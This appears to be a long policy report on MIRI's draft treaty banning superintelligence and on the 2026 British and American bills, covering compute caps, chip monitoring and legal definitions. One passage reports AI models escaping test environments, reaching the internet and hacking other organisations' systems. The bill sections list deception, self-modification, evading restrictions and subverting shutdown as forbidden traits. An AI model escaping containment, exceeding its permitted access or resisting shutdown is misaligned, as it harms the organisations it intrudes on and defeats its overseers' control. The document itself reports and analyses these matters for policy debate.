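Less than a month after the Statement on Superintelligence, which did not specify how a ban would work, four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI system, track the chips used for training, and restrict research that would make those limits ineffective.

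### The book behind the treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the reason for the treaty in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They argue that humanity will die out if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, and they demand a strong international agreement that forbids its development. Members of both houses of Congress had asked MIRI which laws would help. The institute put an early version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website with the admission "We are not policy experts". That version made a central international authority responsible for most of the work of checking compliance. The November draft leaves much more of this work to American and Chinese intelligence services, because MIRI expects both governments to insist on checking for themselves.

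Readers can support the treaty without sharing the book's near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance, a common figure among experts, would be enough to justify it. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The argument has little force for someone like Dean Ball, who put the risk of a lethal AI takeover at around 0.01%.

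### Why the draft limits computation instead of capability

Article I forbids members from developing or deploying superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but that is so hard to predict that they limit the computation used in training instead, as Miotti and Aguirre did.

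The draft treaty is also meant to stop people from building superintelligence by accident. An existing treaty on blinding laser weapons bans only lasers specifically designed to blind people. A similar rule for AI would not cover accidental development, and neither would a ban on "deliberate" development, the wording in ControlAI's campaign plan.

Under the draft treaty, anyone who trains a system above the computation limits without permission is legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, regardless of their intent or what the system can do. An investigator would therefore only have to establish the size of the training run.

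### The training thresholds

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would employ the specialists, maintain the technical rules and coordinate inspections. The rules for a training run depend on its size and on whether it creates a new model or modifies an existing one:

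| Computation in the run | First training of a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The Technical Body could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work it considered safe.

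The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is the figure Miotti proposed in 2023 and a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more computation than that, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make a run of that size more powerful by the time any treaty takes effect. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and that its members scrapped dozens of large warships.

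Unlike Miotti's treaty, this one would let people keep using existing models. Developers have published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall every copy. Governments could still prevent large modifications, which is why the treaty sets a lower limit on further training.

The ceilings apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could try to split 10²³ FLOP of further training into a dozen runs, each too small to require a report. Aguirre's counting method avoids this weakness.

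### Which chip clusters owners must declare

Small users could also ignore the ceilings if nobody knew which chips they had. The draft therefore requires members to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would come near the limit.

Scher and colleagues matched this number to the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone trying to cheat with a legal, undeclared cluster could therefore do a modest training run in secret, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

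The limit is meant to prevent training runs much smaller than the largest ones of 2025. Some readers thought it needlessly strict, since 16 chips would take many centuries to repeat those largest runs, but a limit of 160 chips would allow a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks.

### Finding and moving the chips

Large data centres are the easiest to find. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can see the power lines and the waste heat. The institute thinks that intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters as small as 10,000 chips. It suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use enough electricity to disguise a data centre.

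National authorities would be mainly responsible for finding smaller clusters. They would require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and interview people who build and maintain data centres. They might also pose as buyers or sellers to catch smugglers. This would matter most in China, where Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s.

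The authors propose to start with the largest clusters:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Authorities locate it by | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Above 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Above 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Above 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

On this schedule, authorities would find most clusters at about the time their owners could finish a prohibited run. The very largest clusters could finish one within hours, but governments should know where those are before the agreement begins. Article V is stricter and gives members only 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The two-year schedule is more realistic because, according to the paper, clusters of fewer than 100 chips would probably be quite difficult to find.

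Large data centres could stay where they are if inspectors could secure them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to larger sites, where their owners could use them remotely. Members would need approval before transferring chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The coalition would also have to track new chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factories to the declared sites, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's own chip industry would make monitoring harder, though the paper still considers it feasible. Taiwan would probably not be able to sign as a state, so the paper suggests copying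 the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would mainly need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange much more data than chips that run one. Slow cables between the chips would therefore let a data centre run an existing version of ChatGPT but make training its successor impractical.

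Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could repeat some of the declared jobs to check the results. Inspectors could also use cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Controls built into the chips, like those Aguirre wants, could eventually replace many of the inspectors, but the authors expect reliable versions to take two to five years to develop.

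Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks, with fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it would give them an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

A member that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve every inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The council's findings about violations would also require consensus, and neither country is likely to vote against itself.

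The draft treaty relies on other evidence to compensate. The United States and China would each run their own intelligence operations, and the Technical Body would give them all its information. Members would protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum. An American or Chinese violation would therefore be easier to discover than to punish through the council.

### The restrictions on research

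Better methods would weaken these thresholds, as they would Aguirre's caps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁴ at the start, and 16 chips could do that much computation in three days without anyone having to report it. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

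The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered chips, outside monitored sites
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The first kind leads towards superintelligence. The other three would make it harder to verify that members were keeping the agreement. A division of the Technical Body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

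The institute's paper acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The draft treaty would forbid members to fund, teach, publish or host banned research, so a lecturer could break the rules by explaining a method to students. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, and the coalition could monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for this oversight to be feasible, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

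The institute hopes the treaty will have negligible effects outside AI. This seems optimistic for the restrictions on chips, because some of the manufacturing processes involved also produce chips for smartphones. The treaty's restrictions would also face legal trouble in the United States. The closest precedent the institute cites is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

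### A university group that wants to train a model

The rules would affect many people outside the leading AI companies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s. For example, a Canadian university group with 32 H100s could train a language model from scratch with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the ceiling, in about ten weeks if the chips ran at half their top speed.

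The group's cluster is over the limit, so the chips would have to move to a monitored site. The university would still own them, and the researchers would log in remotely. Before training began, the Canadian government would send the Technical Body the group's code, its data and an estimate of the computation. If the data included private medical records, staff could examine them under supervision but not copy them.

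An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline for their decision. They would check that the group used only methods on an approved list, so they could reject a project for planning to try a new training algorithm. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the run if it found worrying abilities. It could also test the finished model.

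If the group used the same amount of computation to improve an existing open model, the run would be illegal, because the treaty would cap such further training at 10²³ FLOP. A model that only read X-rays might qualify for a medical exception. If the group cut its run to 10²² FLOP, it could train the model in its own building on eight H100s in about two weeks without reporting it to anyone. It still could not use those chips to study how to train general models much more efficiently, because the research restrictions would apply at any scale.

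### States that refuse to join

Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries. The institute expects this to be a strong reason to join, since a country that stayed out would have trouble getting the hardware to run even existing models.

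Members with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could impose sanctions, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If these measures failed, or there was no time to try them, Article XII would let members sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Yudkowsky had called for such strikes in a single sentence in 2023, and Scher and colleagues add conditions. An attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government, and the Executive Council would review the attack afterwards.

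These rules might restrain members, but they do little to reassure a country outside the agreement that could be struck. Members would agree not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, while a non-member would have promised nothing and might retaliate. The institute bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which protects self-defence. That article refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack, so it is a stretch to use it to justify striking a data centre in a country that has attacked nobody. The institute cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that other states will accept it as lawful.

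Article XII also applies to members. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to let the others remove or disable its large chip clusters, and they could still attack it if it began work on superintelligence. The paper concedes that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The paper mentions stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

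### How the rules would change and when they would end

The head of the Technical Body could change the computation thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if delay would be dangerous. An emergency change would expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. To inform these decisions, the Technical Body would test models from the monitored band to measure how much capability a given amount of computation now produced. All members would hold a review conference every three years.

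The draft treaty has no end date and no conditions for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring. World leaders might add others, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues think meeting the conditions could take decades. Their list does not include the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence demands.

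The Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus, while other treaty members can only make recommendations. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the ban in place by itself, and the two together could end it over the objections of every other country.

### Limits that the authors admit and outside criticism

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the treaty soon, and the United States and China may never agree to it. It suggests beginning with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by advance notice of major training runs. MIRI also accepts that its plan would give up some beneficial uses of AI, end the United States' technological lead, hurt industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

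Another admitted weakness is that the chips would still exist, so a government that openly broke the agreement could start a prohibited run at once. By the authors' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. In the five days the draft gives a member to answer a complaint, the same cluster could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The authors decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already use, and they think good monitoring and a credible threat of force would be enough.

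The plan also assumes that existing models are too weak to do much AI research. If a model could substantially automate that research, just running it would be dangerous, and inspectors would have to monitor what every data centre used its models for. The authors judged in August 2025 that models had not obviously reached that point. They warn that monitoring could become much harder, or even impossible, if governments wait.

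Cheating is a concern even without better models. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version, that compliance would be hard to verify. Someone could try to train a model across many small clusters, each below the limit, connected over the internet. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced a research report on this problem.

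Some critics fear the government powers the plan requires, including surveillance of researchers and control of computing. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race is worse for freedom, because one to ten people might end up in charge of an obedient superintelligence. This is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting the surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

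Other critics share the institute's fear of superintelligence but think the ban would slow the work needed to make it safe. They want researchers to study the most capable models that people can still control, and perhaps to use those models as research assistants. They also worry that the agreement will collapse before a slower effort succeeds. The institute answers that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. The draft does let the Technical Body approve larger runs for safety tests, but this exception covers only computation, so a team that needed a new training method might still run into the restrictions on research.

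## The British and American bills of 2026

In September 2026, members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills to ban superintelligence, about two weeks apart. Unlike the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a national ban does not need a foreign government's consent, but a legislature has to pass its wording and a court has to be able to interpret it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected both bills to fears about powerful systems escaping human control.

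Several AI models had escaped that summer. OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three organisations. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, and Meta blamed a configuration mistake. Those two cases are evidence of careless testing more than of models that can defeat good security, but OpenAI's models did break out of an environment meant to isolate them.

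### The British definition

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. ControlAI had drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three aims: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to have Britain begin leading negotiations for an international agreement. The aims follow the order of *A Narrow Path*, which also begins with national law.

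The bill would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligence. The inclusion of "operation" matters in Britain because most of the companies that might build such a system are American or Chinese. A ban on development alone would let a British firm run a system built abroad.

Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition does not mention human intelligence, whereas ControlAI's campaign plan had used "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", which a court could hardly measure. The bill is closer to the group's German campaign statement, which refers to national security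 and human oversight.

This definition produces some odd results. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be legal if it had no way of getting around the authorities. A hacking program that could shut down police and military communications might count as a superintelligence even if it could do nothing else. An AI that taught terrorists to make a virus could do more damage but would probably fall outside the definition, because the damage would not come from disabling the authorities.

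The test is what a system can do. A superintelligence that had never defied anyone would still be able to, so its developer would still be breaking the law. The test also depends on who the "relevant human authorities" are. If they are only public bodies such as the police and regulators, a model that escaped its own developer's control might not be covered.

A regulator would struggle to prove that a system met this definition before the system did any damage. Scher and colleagues had the same problem with their definition in the draft treaty, and relied on limits on computation instead. Sobel's bill relies on controlling precursors.

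ControlAI has changed what it means by "precursor". In *A Narrow Path*, precursors are abilities, such as the ability to improve other AI systems. In the bill, according to Mondaq, they are resources or inputs that someone could use to develop superintelligence. The word has much the same meaning in chemical weapons law, where it refers to the ingredients of a weapon. The government would monitor and restrict these inputs to keep them from contributing materially to a superintelligence. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate for such controls.

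Controlling inputs has the advantage that officials can count chips before anyone trains a model on them, whereas they can test a model's abilities only after training. But every serious AI project uses the same inputs, so someone must decide which projects are harmless. The bill would leave much of that decision to ministers, who currently do not want the bill passed.

### The letter to Burnham and the government's refusal

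On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and ranged from John McDonnell on the left of Labour to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister.

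The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement, starting with "a coalition of the willing". The G20 is a sensible place to raise the subject because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so a coalition that waited for every member would probably never form. A British statute could require ministers to seek a treaty but could not require other countries to sign it.

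The letter's 70 signatories are roughly one in twenty members of the two houses. By the end of 2025, 100 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign, but the early supporters had endorsed a statement about extinction risk and binding regulation. The letter asked for much more than that statement and had fewer signatories than the campaign had supporters.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. That left it almost no chance of passing, because Sobel is a backbencher and had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that private members' bills rarely become law, that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, and that Sobel's was unlikely to get much further. The Commons scheduled the second reading, when MPs first debate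 a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, Ten Minute Rule bills normally wait behind other private members' bills, and once time runs out a single MP can stop one by calling "object".

The British bill may still add to the pressure for some kind of AI law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI bill, and some peers are frustrated that the comprehensive legislation promised under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, never appeared. Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence. The government has still not moved towards a ban, and it has rejected a "kill switch" for turning off AI models in an emergency.

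ControlAI has also campaigned in Germany and the United States. Sanders and Casar's bill has attracted the most attention of the American bills.

### The first American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI work and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

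In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that accompanied the announcement, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in two ways. One was a system that could "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a "broad range" of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other was a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government.

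The first of these covers AI that matches humans across a broad range of tasks, which is what most people mean by AGI, so a law with this wording would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. Some campaigners want that. Aguirre's plan, for example, puts full AGI under rules that nobody can currently meet. But many people who fear superintelligence would accept a system no more capable than a person, and they could have supported the bill without noticing that it would ban such a system too.

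OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the permanent ban described in the summary would cover a product that had just gone on sale.

### What the later wording lets through

The wording had changed by 23 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second definition now covers a system that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

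Two things are different in the first definition. A system now has to be better than humans, where before it only had to be as good, and it has to be better in most domains, where before a broad range was enough. Imagine that a court divided human thinking into 100 fields and compared a system with people in each of them:

| Imagined system | Does the September 3 summary cover it? | Does the bill as introduced cover it? | Does the British bill cover it? |
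|---|---|---|---|
| Equals humans in all 100 fields and beats them in none | Yes | No | Only if it could defeat the authorities |
| Beats humans in 40 fields and trails in 60 | Yes, if 40 fields are a "broad range" | No | Only if it could defeat the authorities |
| Beats humans in 60 fields and trails in 40 | Yes | Yes | Only if it could defeat the authorities |
| Does nothing but hack, and could paralyse a government | Possibly, as a threat to the American government | Possibly, if that would disempower humanity | Probably, if it threatened Britain |

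The later wording therefore permits AGI in the usual sense, at least on paper. But no real system will be exactly level with people in every field. One that roughly matches them overall will be ahead in about half, so a company could unintentionally turn a legal model into a superintelligence, as the wording defines it, with a couple of modest updates.

Neither wording makes clear which humans a system must outperform. A model might beat the average adult in most fields years before it beat the best specialist in each. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this ambiguity by requiring a system to outperform "all humans", a much higher standard than either American version sets. People would also argue about how to divide up the fields. If a court counted law as one field and each programming language as a separate field, a good coding model would look far more general than it is.

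### Six forbidden traits

The change matters less than it seems, because the bill also forbids systems that show any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Del Schlangen's reading of the text in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines such a characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, and would count use solely within a company as deployment.

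The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When they announced the bill, the sponsors also mentioned the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

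A system that equalled humans in all 100 fields would equal AI researchers in theirs, so it could automate their work and the bill would forbid it. It could presumably also deceive people as well as a person can. The later definition of superintelligence does not cover AGI, but the list of traits would still prohibit it. The bill would allow a system that is good at many things but poor at AI research, hacking, weapons design and deception. It is not clear that anyone knows how to build one, since a model that can write excellent software is already most of the way to being a good AI engineer.

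Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The sponsors stated in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and the bill lists both traits. He allows that people could argue over how much help counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. Sanders and Casar could reply that they think today's models are too dangerous, so a law that prohibited them would be working as intended. That reply is consistent, but it makes a different case from the one the bill's title suggests.

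*A Narrow Path* restricts what people do with AI, so a bank could keep a coding assistant that an AI company could not use to build its next model. The American bill bans a system because of its capacity, regardless of who uses it or how, so the bank would lose its assistant too. The American bill's approach is easier to enforce because inspectors do not have to monitor what thousands of engineers do with a model, but it also takes systems away from many people who were never going to build a superintelligence.

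Deception is the broadest item on the list. Almost any capable language model can write a convincing lie when a user asks for one, and poker programs bluff. A court would probably read the list in light of the general definition and ask whether the deception in question could lead to superintelligence. Until a court rules, a company can't be sure whether the item covers its system.

### The pause and what follows it

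The pause is separate from both bans and applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The Standard reports that the House bill counts both integer and floating-point operations. Counting only floating-point operations would leave a loophole, because developers can do some of their arithmetic with whole numbers.

The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the secretary would have to lower the threshold to about 10²⁴ after two years to keep it at the same level of capability. A secretary who disliked the pause could presumably raise it instead.

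The pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its creation by Congress in November 2002, but it took over 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit most of its experts, often in competition with the companies it regulated. A president could also prolong the pause for years by leaving posts vacant, or end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving weak rules.

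Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. An advisory board of scientists would assist the department. The department could inspect models and order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

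A company that had just finished training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations when the bill became law would not be allowed to release it or train it further. Read literally, the rule against modification would also stop a company from retraining a model it had already released, even to fix a safety fault, unless the final text or the department made an exception.

Once the pause ended, the company would apply for a charter and submit the model for review. If the reviewers found that it could do much of the work of an AI research team, a charter would not help, because that ability is permanently forbidden. The department's duties include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the company might save the model by training the ability out of it. It would then have to convince the reviewers that the model had lost the ability and not just learned to refuse.

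The bill's pause would constrain companies first, but its ban on systems with any of the six traits would last longer. Under the pause, a company that met every safety rule the department wrote would still have to stop at the same point as everyone else. Casar told reporters that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI. The pause would not apply to systems below the threshold, but the bill would still forbid any that had one of the six traits.

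### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from working in the AI industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

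The 20-year sentence would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside the companies, who broke the law recklessly. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A chief executive could be guilty if she approved a training run after her own staff had warned that the model might be able to automate AI research, even if she hoped it would not be. An executive who had received no warning probably could not be found reckless.

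Schlangen criticizes the bill for punishing recklessness, since people could go to prison without meaning to break the law. But a rule that punished only intent would be as easy to escape as the ban on "deliberate" development in ControlAI's campaign plan, since almost any developer could say that the forbidden ability had come as a surprise. Recklessness is a reasonable middle course between requiring intent and presuming it, as the draft treaty does. However, it may perversely make an executive who never asked her staff about the risks harder to convict than one who did.

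### Supporters and critics

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, though their reasons fit a temporary ban at least as well as a permanent one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought that superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". The Statement on Superintelligence allows that superintelligence could one day go right, so it would have suited both of them.

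Not all groups that share the sponsors' fears have backed their bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements and export controls official American policy, but the pause would not depend on them.

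The conservative outlet Blaze Media took the danger seriously but objected to the remedy. Its article *Bern notice* cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in fiscal 2025 and the government's deficits as reasons not to trust Washington with a harder task, but concedes that these comparisons prove nothing about an AI regulator. Its better argument is that each new administration could use the proposed department against companies or opinions it disliked, because a cabinet department answers to the president and this one would decide which advanced systems could exist and which features their makers had to remove. An independent commission would reduce that risk, and *A Narrow Path* proposes regulators who are reasonably independent of politicians.

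Trump opposes the whole approach. The bill would require companies to get a license before releasing new models, and one of his executive orders rules out such a requirement. Around the time of the September announcement, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would only have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely.

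### After the November elections

Both versions of the American bill went to committee, the Senate's to Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House's to Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had left committee by November. Republicans controlled both chambers, and bills that the majority party dislikes normally stay in committee.

Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda from the first day. Voters had also approved about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures around the country to restrict data centres. Landes warns against reading these as votes on superintelligence, since the local campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise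 and strain on infrastructure.

Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 will expire in early January 2027 and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders announced in a speech that he would do so when the new Congress convenes. The new majority should make hearings and a committee vote much easier to get. Most legislation still needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

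Casar has therefore started to talk about a smaller bill. In an interview released on 11 November, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican support. It would presumably leave out the new department and the general pause, which conservatives such as the Blaze writer dislike most.

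The full bill gives Casar little basis for a narrower ban. Reason found that it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. When asked on the podcast how the narrower ban would work, Casar pointed back to the full bill, whose closest provision is the trait about automating AI research. If he copies that provision, his short bill will still forbid any model capable of automating AI research, including models that hospitals and banks use for other purposes. If he forbids only the use of AI to improve AI, as *A Narrow Path* does, he will have to specify how much help a coding assistant may give AI developers.

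## Can the forbidden capability be defined well enough to enforce?

Every proposal has a version of the problem Casar had with his shorter bill. Officials must be able to apply a ban to a particular system, ideally before anyone has built it, and the ban should stop the systems people fear without stopping many others. The proposals identify a forbidden system by its superiority to humans, its power to overcome human authorities, some narrower dangerous ability, or the computation used to build it.

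### Superiority to humans

In the X post announcing his ban, Sanders described superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human", according to Axios. To qualify under his bill, a system need only exceed humans in most domains, which is much easier. A court could not apply either phrase without deciding how well humans perform and what counts as a domain.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms: 50% for "competent", 90% for "expert", 99% for "virtuoso" and 100% for "superhuman". A legislature could copy one of these percentages into a bill. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and vision, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and a system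 that matches a well-educated adult in all ten scores 100%. The paper puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at a little under 60%.

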